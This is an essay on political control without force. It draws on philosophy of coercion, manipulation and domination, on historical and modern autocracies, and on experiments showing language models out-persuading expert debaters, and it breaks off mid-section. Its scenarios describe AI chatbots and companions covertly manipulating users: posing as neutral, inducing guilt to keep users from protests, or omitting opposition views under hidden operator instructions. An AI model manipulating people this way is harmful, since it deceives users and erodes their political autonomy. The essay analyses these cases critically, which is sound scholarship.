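# Political control without force: AI persuasion, emotional leverage, rewards and the concentration of power

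## What does political control without coercion mean?

Political control without coercion means steering a population through what people believe, want or depend on, with little or no use of force or threats. Rulers and parties have long used schooling, patronage, newspapers and public ceremony for this purpose. Some modern autocrats rule mainly by convincing the public that they are competent, a pattern political scientists call informational autocracy. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds systems that can hold a separate conversation with every citizen, keep lonely people company, score conduct, and answer questions that people once took to a library or a friend. A ruler, a party or a company could use these systems to get its way without threatening anyone.

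How worrying this is depends partly on the kind of influence involved. Objecting only to threats would permit almost every other kind of influence, but calling every successful campaign manipulation would condemn ordinary democratic politics. Philosophers and political theorists have terms for the cases in between, but they disagree about them, and some of the disagreements matter more when the influence comes from a machine.

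### Threats, reasons and offers

Coercion means getting someone to comply by force, or by a threat to make them worse off. A government coerces when its police drag people from a square, and also when it threatens to imprison anyone who gathers there tomorrow. Most recent philosophy on the subject starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry summarizes as a list of conditions. The coercer wants to stop someone from doing something, and announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it. The target believes the announcement and refrains, partly to avoid that consequence. Nozick's list covers only threats. Other philosophers also include direct force, reasonably, because states use the two together. A prison, for example, holds its inmates with walls as well as penalties for escape.

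Persuasion means changing someone's belief or action by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes it from coercion with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to stay late. She can point out that late shifts would bring more commission because customers shop later on long summer days. She can also offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who goes home. The argument and the pay leave the decision with the staff, while the threat leaves them only one acceptable option.

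Susser and colleagues count the overtime pay as persuasion too, because the manager offers it openly and the staff may refuse. For politics, it is better to call the pay an inducement, meaning an offer that makes people better off if they comply than they would otherwise have been. Citizens can comply for a payment without having any view of the policy, whereas those who accept an argument for it do have a view, which they may drop after hearing a better argument.

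The line between an inducement and a threat is not obvious, because both have the same logical form. A robber and a shopkeeper can each say, "I will bring about C if and only if you do A." The usual test compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation they would otherwise have been in. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. A passer-by who refuses a robber gets hurt, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep their wallets, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who refuses a travel agent gets no holiday, but nobody normally gets a free one, so the agent has made an offer.

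Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat then depends on which of two meanings "normally" has. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave has learned to expect (the predictive baseline), but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a person (the moral baseline). When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion became the standard treatment, chose the moral baseline and added a second condition. In his account, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the person worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial.

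David Zimmerman raised a complication that applies well to states and monopolies. Suppose an employer offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island and also prevents the building of boats. Zimmerman considers the offer coercive because he compares it with the life that person could have had after sailing home. One may answer that blocking the boats is the coercion, not offering the wage. Either way, it matters whether the person making an offer also removed the alternatives.

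### Two accounts of manipulation

Manipulation means influencing people by hiding the influence, deceiving them, or exploiting a weakness instead of offering reasons. Philosophers disagree about which of these features makes influence manipulative.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator covertly steers someone's decisions, typically by finding and exploiting a vulnerability such as a common bias or a feeling of guilt. The influence counts as hidden if the target is unaware of it, or if it violates assumptions that people can usually rely on. Graphic health warnings on cigarette packets are their example of open influence, because smokers can understand that a health agency wants to put them off smoking without knowing the psychology of disgust. But if it later emerged that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the warnings, hoping to move people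 from smoking to drinking, smokers would rightly feel manipulated by the same warnings.

People can manipulate others with true statements. Susser and colleagues describe friends who secretly agree to post accurate articles about alcohol and weight gain where a drinker will see them. The drinker stays sober and is glad of it, but has unknowingly acted on the friends' plan. On Susser and colleagues' account, accidental influence is not manipulation, because someone must intend to hide the influence.

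Contrary to this view, much manipulation happens openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives peer pressure, guilt trips and nagging as examples. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone conceals nothing. Susser and colleagues reply that open pressure is coercion if the target can't resist it, and that a target who could resist but gives in has simply acted on bad reasons. This describes guilt trips poorly, because a person can see one coming, resent it, think it gives them no reason at all to comply, and still give in.

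Robert Noggle's rival account defines manipulation by its intended result, which is a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of its standard. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. Charm and emotional blackmail are difficult cases for this account. Someone who gives in because a friend will otherwise sulk may have judged the situation quite accurately, so it is hard to say which mental state is faulty.

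Noggle has since widened the theory. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses a version in which manipulators induce mistakes, including faulty beliefs and emotions. Giving in to pressure is another sort of mistake, because the target acts against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Whether all manipulative pressure works that way remains an open question. Susser and colleagues had instead criticised the earlier version as too broad. Friends who openly display fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink may well lead that person into a bad choice, but Susser and colleagues argue that this isn't manipulation, because the drinker knows what the friends are doing.

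Noggle originally judged the fault by the influencer's own standards, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls his account influencer-centered. This matters for propaganda because it implies that an official who spreads a falsehood in good faith is mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, judge the fault objectively and could count the sincere official as a manipulator.

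Both accounts are hard to apply to machines, because it is unclear whether a program intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several responses. One can drop the requirement of intent, keep it and conclude that software never manipulates, or say that software manipulates in a looser sense. Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, a disregard for whether one's influence shows people any real reasons. A related option is to blame designers who took too little care over how their system would influence people. This last option has the most to recommend it for political purposes, because it leaves someone accountable for the result.

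El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), a team largely from Google DeepMind that included Susser, tried to turn the philosophy into working definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call an AI system's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Both definitions depend on the output's likely effects rather than the machine's intentions. The team concedes that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

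Influence can be non-coercive and still cause harm, because the term describes only the method. Susser and colleagues explicitly decline to treat coercion as less bad or more acceptable than manipulation. In a second article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that online manipulation harms people's autonomy, and that this harm is deeper than any loss of money. Even honest persuasion can cause harm, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of someone who follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. Successful manipulation can also weaken political resistance, because the people subjected to it may defend the arrangement. People under coercion, by contrast, nearly always know it, can name who is doing it, and can wait for a chance to resist.

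### Power that nobody sees or uses

Political scientists once looked for power by asking who wins. Robert Dahl and colleagues studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, to see whether a supposed elite regularly got its way. They found that different groups prevailed on different issues and concluded that no single elite ruled. The political theorist Steven Lukes calls this approach the one-dimensional view. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that the powerful also control which issues come up for decision, by censorship or by procedures that deny some grievances a hearing. To this second dimension Lukes added a third, in which the powerful can shape what people want so that no grievance forms. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013) quotes Lukes's suggestion that this is "the supreme exercise of power".

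The third dimension is hard to study. Lukes defines power over people as affecting them against their interests, and if they do not complain, someone else has to say what their interests are. The anthropologist James Scott doubted that rulers often succeed in shaping people's desires. He studied slaves, serfs and other subordinate groups and found people who pretended to consent in public and dissented where their masters could not hear. Silence may therefore come from shaped desires, hidden fear or real approval. Randomised experiments can show that a message changed a person's view, but not that the new view is bad for that person.

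Lukes is concerned with power that works unnoticed, while the philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with power that its holder may never use. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. He defines domination as being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not they ever do. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking about the government but lets the worker speak. The worker has latitude but lacks liberty, because the speech depends on the employer's permission. This is true even if the worker doesn't know about the employer's power. Pettit regards domination as clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, such as communicating, associating with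 others and managing one's own affairs.

Pettit's list includes both misrepresentation and force. An unchecked power to mislead people about their options is therefore a dominating power in the same sense as an unchecked power to jail them, though the harm may be smaller.

Critics say that, on this account, domination is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the examples of a gifted talker, who could talk gullible people out of their savings, and a carer, who could injure a patient. The best answer is that penalties count as limits on power, so a carer who would face prison for hurting a patient cannot do so at will in the relevant sense. Pettit's school does not count self-restraint, because a promise by the powerful to behave well does not reduce their power. If that is right, a company's voluntary pledge of political neutrality does nothing to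 end its domination of the people who rely on its product. Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, objects mainly to being ranked beneath another human being, and holds that such ranking exists only where people register it. On his view, a user who knows nothing of a company's power, and who faces a corporation instead of a person, would have no such complaint.

### What a language model is

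Most of the AI systems discussed here are built on language models, which are programs trained on a very large amount of text to produce writing a fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. After this first stage of training, a model tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) reports that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered a question about cold weather and global warming with the claim that global warming was a hoax.

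Developers therefore train the model further. In one common method, people rate or compare its answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers these raters prefer. Burtell and Woodside cite a test of truthful answering on which OpenAI's later model GPT-4 scored roughly 29 per cent before this stage and 59 per cent after it. Because the method reinforces whatever the raters prefer, it could strengthen flattery or a party line as readily as accuracy.

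The business or agency that builds a product on a model, usually called the operator, can also shape the model's answers. It can place written instructions, normally hidden from the user, before every conversation to set the assistant's name, tone, aims and forbidden topics. The operator can rewrite these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so two products built on the same model can handle the same question differently. A user who sees only the answer usually cannot tell whether a slant in it came from the text the model first learned from, its later training or the operator's instructions.

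### Four cases

Suppose a ministry runs a chatbot that says only true things but argues one side of a pension reform. It threatens nobody, so it is not coercive. On the hidden-influence account, this counts as persuasion if the chatbot is labelled as presenting the ministry's case for reform, because citizens can discount what they read as they would a barrister's speech. It counts as manipulation if the ministry presents the chatbot as a neutral reference service, even though every sentence is true, because citizens are relying on an assumption the ministry knows is false. For Noggle, the label matters less than the officials' state of mind. Officials are manipulating citizens if they leave out the costs to create a picture they know is lopsided, but not if they sincerely think the costs are unimportant.

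A second government takes a benefit that everyone once had, say half-price rail travel, and makes it conditional on a citizenship score. Against the predictive baseline, this is a threat in the first year. Twenty years later, people have grown up expecting to pay full fare, and the same rule has become an offer. This is a serious defect in the predictive baseline as a guide to politics, since a ruler can turn any threat into an offer by waiting long enough. The moral baseline does not change with expectations, but it requires a decision about what people are owed. If they have no claim to cheap travel, the discount is an inducement. If the score counts political loyalty, one can argue that people are owed equal treatment whatever their opinions, which would make the scheme a threat, though probably one too mild to meet Wertheimer's second condition. If the benefit were hospital treatment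 instead of rail travel, the scheme would plainly be coercive.

The scoring scheme is not manipulative as long as its rules are public and easy to understand. A secret formula would make it manipulative, and the way scores are displayed might too. Susser and colleagues describe how the ride-hailing company Uber told drivers who tried to log off that they were ten dollars short of an arbitrary earnings figure, which exploited people's known preoccupation with reaching goals.

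The third case concerns an AI companion, a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Its user mentions a plan to join a protest, and it replies with expressions of hurt. For Noggle, this is clearly manipulation if the designers know that the program feels nothing, since they are inducing guilt that does not fit the situation. For Susser and colleagues, an open guilt trip is not manipulation, but its purpose may be hidden. If the operator has instructed the companion to keep users away from protests, and the user does not know that a political client is behind the hurt replies, both accounts again count this as manipulation. If nobody planned the effect, for instance because training for long conversations happened to produce clinging replies, there is no manipulator under the hidden-influence account, but there is still one under Klenk's negligence account.

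Hurt feelings alone do not amount to coercion. An AI companion that says it will end the relationship if the user goes to a protest is making a threat, but the threat is coercive only if the user could not reasonably be expected to bear the loss. Most people could, but someone with no other company might not, and how many users are in that position is an empirical question.

In the last case, an assistant never mentions the opposition. A voter who asks about tax plans gets an accurate description of the government's plan and nothing else. Again, no one threatens the voter. If the operator arranged the omission, it counts as manipulation on both accounts, because the influence is covert and leaves the voter with a false idea of the choices on offer. If the omission is accidental, because the training text contained very little of the opposition's material, there is no manipulator on either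 account. Lukes's third dimension can still apply, since Lukes allows that the powerful may shape other people's wants without intending to.

On Pettit's definition, an operator can have power over voters even if its assistant is scrupulously fair. Voters who depend on the assistant are already under the operator's power if the operator could introduce the omission tomorrow by editing a hidden instruction, and no court, regulator or competitor could prevent it.

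## How did earlier rulers combine force, propaganda and popularity?

No ruler can personally collect every tax or guard every street, so governing a country takes the cooperation of many people. The philosopher David Hume was surprised at how easily rulers get this cooperation. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have only opinion to support them. He thought this was as true of military despotisms as of free governments.

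Rulers have usually won cooperation through some mixture of frightening, paying, entertaining and convincing people. In the late twentieth century, many undemocratic governments came to rely less on open violence, but this trend has since reversed in Turkey and Russia.

### Obedience as cooperation

Étienne de La Boétie, later a French judge, was still a student when he wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (1942 translation) around 1550. In it he asks why a million people put up with a single tyrant who has no power except what they give him. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he argues, so he depends on his subjects to spy on and beat one another. La Boétie concluded that nobody needs to attack a tyrant, because he will fall as soon as people stop supporting him.

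They go on supporting him partly from habit. The first generation submits to force, but its children obey willingly because they have never known anything else. Rulers also distract their subjects. When the Lydian capital, Sardis, rebelled against the Persian king Cyrus, he opened brothels, taverns and public games instead of stationing an army there, and according to La Boétie he never had to draw a sword against the Lydians again. Roman emperors handed out wheat, wine and coins to cheering crowds, who forgot that the emperor had taken the money from them. Such a handout is a simple inducement only if one ignores what the emperor took earlier. Zimmerman's islander, whose employer had prevented the building of boats, was in a similar position.

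La Boétie argued that tyrants stay in power above all because many people profit from their rule. He doubted that bodyguards kept a tyrant safe, since they had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved. In his account, five or six favourites share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred people profit under them, and those six hundred find posts for six thousand more, so almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would gain from freedom.

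La Boétie's remedy, to stop obeying, is harder than he made it sound. Someone who refuses alone goes to prison. Refusal is safe only if many people refuse at once, and each has to expect the others to join in. La Boétie partly saw this when he remarked that lovers of liberty under the Ottoman sultan achieved nothing, however numerous they were, because they did not know one another. A ruler can therefore survive without convincing the discontented of anything, as long as they remain isolated from one another.

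The political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished power from violence more sharply in *Reflections on Violence* (1969). She used "power" for what people have when they act together, so it depends on numbers. Violence can to some extent do without numbers because it relies on weapons. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but the advantage lasts only while soldiers obey orders. In the Hungarian Revolution, for example, the weapons changed hands within hours. Arendt argued that no government has ever relied on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers, and slave owners, who were always outnumbered by their slaves, relied on solidarity with other owners. She allowed for one possible future exception, an army of robot soldiers that would let one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button.

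Arendt thought that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign succeeded because it faced England, and that against Stalin or Hitler it would have ended in massacre. In her view, violence can destroy power but can't create it, and governments turn to sheer violence when they are losing power. She also warned that power can oppress people without any violence. A majority with no legal limits can suffocate dissent and produce a "consensus" hardly less coercive than violent suppression.

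### Tocqueville's mild despotism

In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who had travelled in the United States, feared a despotism that most people would find comfortable. The Roman emperors could kill or rob whomever they liked, but they had little control over daily life in the provinces. Tocqueville argued that no ancient ruler could have governed every detail of a large empire, because none had the necessary information or administrative machinery. He thought a modern despotism would be wider and milder, and "would degrade men without tormenting them".

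Tocqueville imagined citizens absorbed in private pleasures, and above them an immense power that looks after their security, manages their affairs and spares them "all the trouble of living". It cares for them like a parent, but tries to keep them children rather than prepare them for adulthood. It covers society with small, complicated rules until people give up using their own will, and rarely forces anyone to act.

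Such a government could be elected. People would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it, consoled that they had picked their own guardians. Tocqueville preferred this to an unaccountable despot, but he expected people who no longer managed their own small affairs to become bad at choosing leaders. As protection, he recommended a free press, strong courts, elected local bodies and private associations large enough to resist the state.

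Tocqueville based this forecast on the character of democratic societies, not on any country where it had come true. But it identifies a danger that La Boétie missed. La Boétie's tyrants use games and handouts to hide their plunder. Tocqueville's guardian really does provide what people want, but its subjects lose the habit of deciding for themselves, and satisfaction surveys would not detect that loss.

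### How informational autocracy is supposed to work

In *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman present a formal theory of rule by opinion. In their model, a ruler may be competent or incompetent. A small, informed elite can tell which, but the general public can't. Everyone prefers a competent ruler because competence raises living standards on average. But living standards also depend on luck, so someone who loses a job cannot be sure whether to blame the government or the world economy.

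The elite can warn the public through independent media, and the ruler can use propaganda to blame hard times on outside events. Citizens then judge the ruler by their living standards, the propaganda and anything they hear from the elite. If they decide he is incompetent, they overthrow him.

To prevent this, the ruler can spend money on propaganda, on censoring independent media, on buying the elite's silence (co-optation) or on police to put down revolts. All of this spending lowers the public's living standards, so too much of it gives people evidence that the ruler is incompetent.

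Censorship and co-optation can replace each other, since both stop the elite's warnings from reaching the public. Each also makes propaganda more useful, because nobody contradicts it. With the right mixture, an incompetent ruler can survive as long as economic shocks are not too large, and his reputation may improve while living standards fall. Citizens in this theory draw sensible conclusions from evidence that the ruler has tampered with. The tampering has to stay hidden, because people who know about censorship will not take a lack of bad news as good news.

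*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes when this method suits a ruler. In poor countries, repression is often cheaper. In highly developed ones, too many people are well informed for the ruler to bribe or censor them all, so democracy is the only stable outcome. In countries between these extremes, either informational autocracy or democracy can prevail, depending largely on how far the state can dominate the media that ordinary people follow.

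If the theory is right, AI could either strengthen or weaken a ruler's control. Cheaper propaganda and censorship would let a ruler buy more of both without cutting living standards. But an AI assistant that gave ordinary citizens the elite's knowledge of how the country is run would enlarge the informed group and make it harder to silence.

### Evidence that open violence declined

To see whether dictators had become less violent, Guriev and Treisman collected records on leaders who first came to power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a nondemocracy. They defined a nondemocracy as a country scoring below 6 on the widely used Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10. They took estimates of political killings and prisoners up to 2015 from more than 950 sources, including human rights reports, newspapers and truth commissions, and grouped leaders by the decade in which they took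 office.

Of the leaders who took power in the 1980s, 62 per cent averaged more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. A political killing here is the killing of a nonviolent person by state agents for political reasons. This includes executions, assassinations, deaths of political prisoners in custody and indiscriminate shooting of unarmed crowds, but not deaths in two-sided fighting.

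Political imprisonment fell too. In the 1970s group, 59 per cent of leaders held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year, against 16 per cent in the 2000s group. The prisoner counts include peaceful protesters whom the police held for more than a few hours. The share of leaders accused of torturing dissidents fell less, from 96 per cent of those who started in the 1980s to 74 per cent of those who started in the 2000s.

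Fewer civil wars and shorter periods in office do not explain the decline in killings. Guriev and Treisman excluded leaders whose rule overlapped with civil wars or major insurgencies, and compared only those who left office after five to ten years. Among these leaders, the share with more than ten killings a year fell from 61 per cent in the 1970s group to 17 per cent in the 2000s group.

The records are biased in opposite directions. Human rights groups and the press now cover more of the world than they did in the 1970s, so older killings are more likely to be missing and the true decline may be steeper than the recorded one. Guriev and Treisman worry most about this bias. But they also argue that modern autocrats hide their violence, and murders that pass for accidents are not counted, which could make the decline look steeper than it was. The 2000s group also has only 32 leaders, so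 28 per cent of it is nine people. The records stop in 2015, so they miss anything those leaders did later.

A fall in killing does not prove that rulers replaced it with managed popularity, so Guriev and Treisman also examined speeches and opinion polls. They compared public addresses by seven openly violent dictators, five informational autocrats and six democratic leaders. Words related to violence made up 1.41 per cent of the violent dictators' speeches, 0.51 per cent of the informational autocrats' and 0.65 per cent of the democrats'. The informational autocrats talked about the economy more than twice as often as the violent dictators. These differences are suggestive, but the researchers chose the leaders by hand, partly according to whose speeches they could find.

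Guriev and Treisman tested the idea of an informed elite more directly with the Gallup World Poll for 2006 to 2017, which surveyed about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They counted people with a completed university-level education as the elite. In countries without a free press, educated people were less likely than everyone else to believe that the media were free, by up to almost 8 percentage points. They also approved less of their country's leaders, although they were more satisfied with their own lives. The two groups gave the same answers about media freedom in countries with a free press.

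All these gaps are in the predicted direction, but 8 points is too small a gap to suggest that the elite knows the truth while the public is wholly deceived. Approval was also lower among the educated in flawed democracies, which could reflect more liberal values as well as better information.

### Singapore and Peru

Guriev and Treisman regard Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, as a pioneer of the method. Early in his rule he held more than 100 political prisoners, but he later relied on quieter techniques. He won over shareholders in the main media companies, whose supposedly independent boards then censored coverage for him, and he used lawsuits against journalists who stepped out of line. In Project Syndicate's early 2023 interview *Sergei Guriev Says More…*, Guriev points out that defamation penalties in Singapore can be large and that a bankrupt cannot stand for parliament.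 Losing a libel case may therefore end a politician's career without a government ban.

Lee was proud of these methods. He recalled telling the Chinese premier Li Peng, after the Tiananmen Square massacre, how he had dealt with communist students who had occupied schools. He had sealed off the area, cut the water and electricity, and told the parents that dysentery was going to spread, and the students left. There were no televised deaths, but the state had used force to create the health risk it warned parents about.

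Peru under President Alberto Fujimori arrived at a similar mixture after more bloodshed. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, organised death squads during the war against the Sendero Luminoso guerrillas. Later, Montesinos paid television stations bribes of a million dollars or more to slant their coverage. When an aide suggested sending death threats to a television magnate, Montesinos refused, citing the trouble the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet had brought on himself. "We will not be so clumsy," he said. Instead, he had the magnate stripped of Peruvian citizenship, and the magnate lost his station under the rules against foreign ownership of the media.

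Most viewers in Peru did not experience this as coercion. Biased news manipulated them, bribes induced some station owners to cooperate, and the magnate was plainly coerced. Most Peruvians saw no violence, partly because of what Montesinos did to a few people out of sight.

### Does the popularity depend on fear?

Guriev and Treisman argue that many citizens of modern autocracies do not want to remove their rulers. Many political scientists think instead that citizens detest their rulers but can't coordinate to remove them. The disagreement matters because Guriev and Treisman's theory assumes that a public that has lost faith in its ruler can remove him. Also, if people pretend to approve out of fear, high approval ratings are weak evidence that the ruler has persuaded them.

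Researchers can test whether people are afraid to give honest answers about a ruler by using a list experiment, which Guriev describes in Democracy Paradox's *Sergei Guriev Revisits Spin Dictators*, an interview from July 2023. Half of a random sample sees the names of four politicians, and the other half sees the same four plus the ruler. Respondents report only how many they support, so they don't have to reveal their view of the ruler. If the first half supports 1.5 politicians on average and the second half 2.1, the difference implies that about 60 per cent of people support the ruler. According to Guriev, such studies suggest that only 10 to 15 per cent of respondents in Putin's Russia were afraid to answer honestly, so ordinary polls there were roughly right.

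That is good evidence that much of the support was sincere. But people form sincere opinions from what they have been able to find out, and rulers use threats to limit that. Fear among a government's critics therefore helps to make it popular with the public. A Russian who had never heard a serious case against the government might approve of it without any fear, while the journalists who could have made that case were facing prosecution or had left the country. Even the strict standard that Guriev and Treisman used to choose informational autocrats for their speech comparison allowed a regime to hold up to 100 political prisoners.

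Visible violence does not always backfire on a ruler. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government's response to an unarmed protest killed more than 25 people. The killings led to wider protest in 30 per cent of the cases and to defections from the security forces in 17 per cent, so more than half of the crackdowns had neither result. Many rulers can reasonably expect violence to work if they lose popularity.

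### The return to repression in Turkey and Russia

Turkey shows that popularity and large-scale repression can go together. After the failed coup of 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government detained tens of thousands of people, and Guriev and Treisman wrote in 2019 that the country may have reverted to overt dictatorship. Yet Erdoğan won the 2023 election with 52 per cent of the vote. Guriev told Democracy Paradox that Erdoğan was genuinely popular, but that he had also kept his strongest rival, the mayor of Istanbul, out of the race and that hundreds of journalists were in jail. Guriev still counted him among the rulers who govern by spin, although this combination of majority support and mass repression does not fit neatly into either of the theory's categories.

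Russia changed more abruptly. Vladimir Putin's approval rating reached about 90 per cent after he annexed Crimea in 2014, but had fallen to 59 per cent by May 2020, as Guriev told Project Syndicate. Meanwhile, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's YouTube videos were reaching millions of people, and sometimes tens of millions. The government had earlier prosecuted him for fraud, as if he were an ordinary criminal. In 2021, it declared his organisation extremist and brutally broke up protests against his arrest. A poll then found that 52 per cent of Russians feared a return to mass repression.

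Guriev believes Putin expected the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 to be another quick success like Crimea, and at first planned to keep ruling as before. Independent media kept operating for the first days of the war. Their audiences grew at an unprecedented rate, and protests spread. About a week after the invasion, the government introduced full censorship. Guriev calls the change a sign of weakness, which fits Arendt's view that governments resort to violence when they are losing power.

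Guriev is defending his own theory, and other explanations are possible. A war that went badly might have led to censorship even if Putin had stayed popular. The crackdown of 2021 came before the war, which suggests that the war was not the whole explanation, but we cannot tell from one country's history how much it contributed.

The reversal also complicates Guriev and Treisman's earlier, more hopeful argument that continued modernisation makes democracy the only stable outcome in the long run. Guriev now says that an increasingly educated and connected public pushed Putin towards repression. The theory allows for both outcomes but does not predict which will happen. Taiwan and Armenia moved from informational autocracy to democracy, while Venezuela moved towards open repression when Nicolás Maduro succeeded Hugo Chávez. Guriev concedes that there have been too few such changes to explain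 the difference.

New information technology has not reliably favoured rulers, either. Guriev and two colleagues found that the spread of mobile internet lowered confidence in almost all governments except those with very little corruption, such as the Nordic ones. He thinks the autocrats who have coped best are those who manage to censor social media, preferably without anyone noticing.

Perhaps the most important lesson from Russia is how quickly it turned to open repression. Putin could move fast because he had always controlled the police and the courts and had the power to close newspapers. Pettit would say that Russians were already dominated even while the government left most of them alone. China's leader, Xi Jinping, never gave up open repression. Guriev and Treisman describe him as using information technology to aim terror more precisely, not to replace it.

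## How well does AI change political views in a conversation?

Language models can change political views within 15 minutes, and the best ones now outperform expert human persuaders in typed conversation. In the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders, AI moved British participants' views on policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. About 2 points of that shift remained five to ten months later.

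Nearly all the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit people online, pay them to take part, assign them at random to see or discuss a message, and then question them. The random assignment makes these studies good evidence of a conversation's effects, but they give little evidence about who would have finished the conversation without being paid.

### How to read the numbers

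In a typical experiment, participants read a statement about a policy and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. They chat with an AI that argues for the statement, then rate their agreement again. If average agreement rises from 40 to 53, the AI may not have caused all 13 points of the increase, because answers also change for other reasons. Some people think harder the second time, and others give the answer they think the researchers want.

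Researchers therefore use a control group, which answers the same questions without the persuasive conversation. If agreement in the control group rises by 2 points, the conversation accounts for only 11 of the 13. Some studies have the control group chat with an AI about a non-political subject, so that just talking to one can't explain the difference.

The result is an average shift in percentage points. A 10-point shift could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Other studies report the share of people who support a policy, where a 10-point shift means ten more supporters in every hundred people. No fixed formula converts one measure into the other. The share of supporters can show a larger shift when many people start near the middle, because a small change of mind is enough to make them supporters.

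To measure whether a change in political views lasts, researchers survey the same people again weeks or months later. Many studies measure views only right after the conversation.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy positions, then had a text conversation with either a human or an AI without being told which. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

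The researchers compared the AI with skilled, motivated people. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching each one. Both groups earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI, and the top performer in each group won £1,000. A later experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

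AI beat all of them, as the averages from Hackenburg and colleagues show.

| Human persuaders | Their shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI led on all ten issues. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

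The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, and their effect was 9.7 points, the best result of any human group. But this was only 1.0 point better than before, which could easily be chance, and the AI in the same experiment was still 4.1 points ahead. Even the best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments.

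The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. This shows that the effect extends beyond questionnaire answers. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy, and very different from changing one's vote.

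None of these effects lasted well. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The people who had talked to an AI about Save the Children donated no more of a second bonus than anyone else.

### Speed and length

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to roughly the debaters' length. These limits cut the AI's lead over the coached debaters to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

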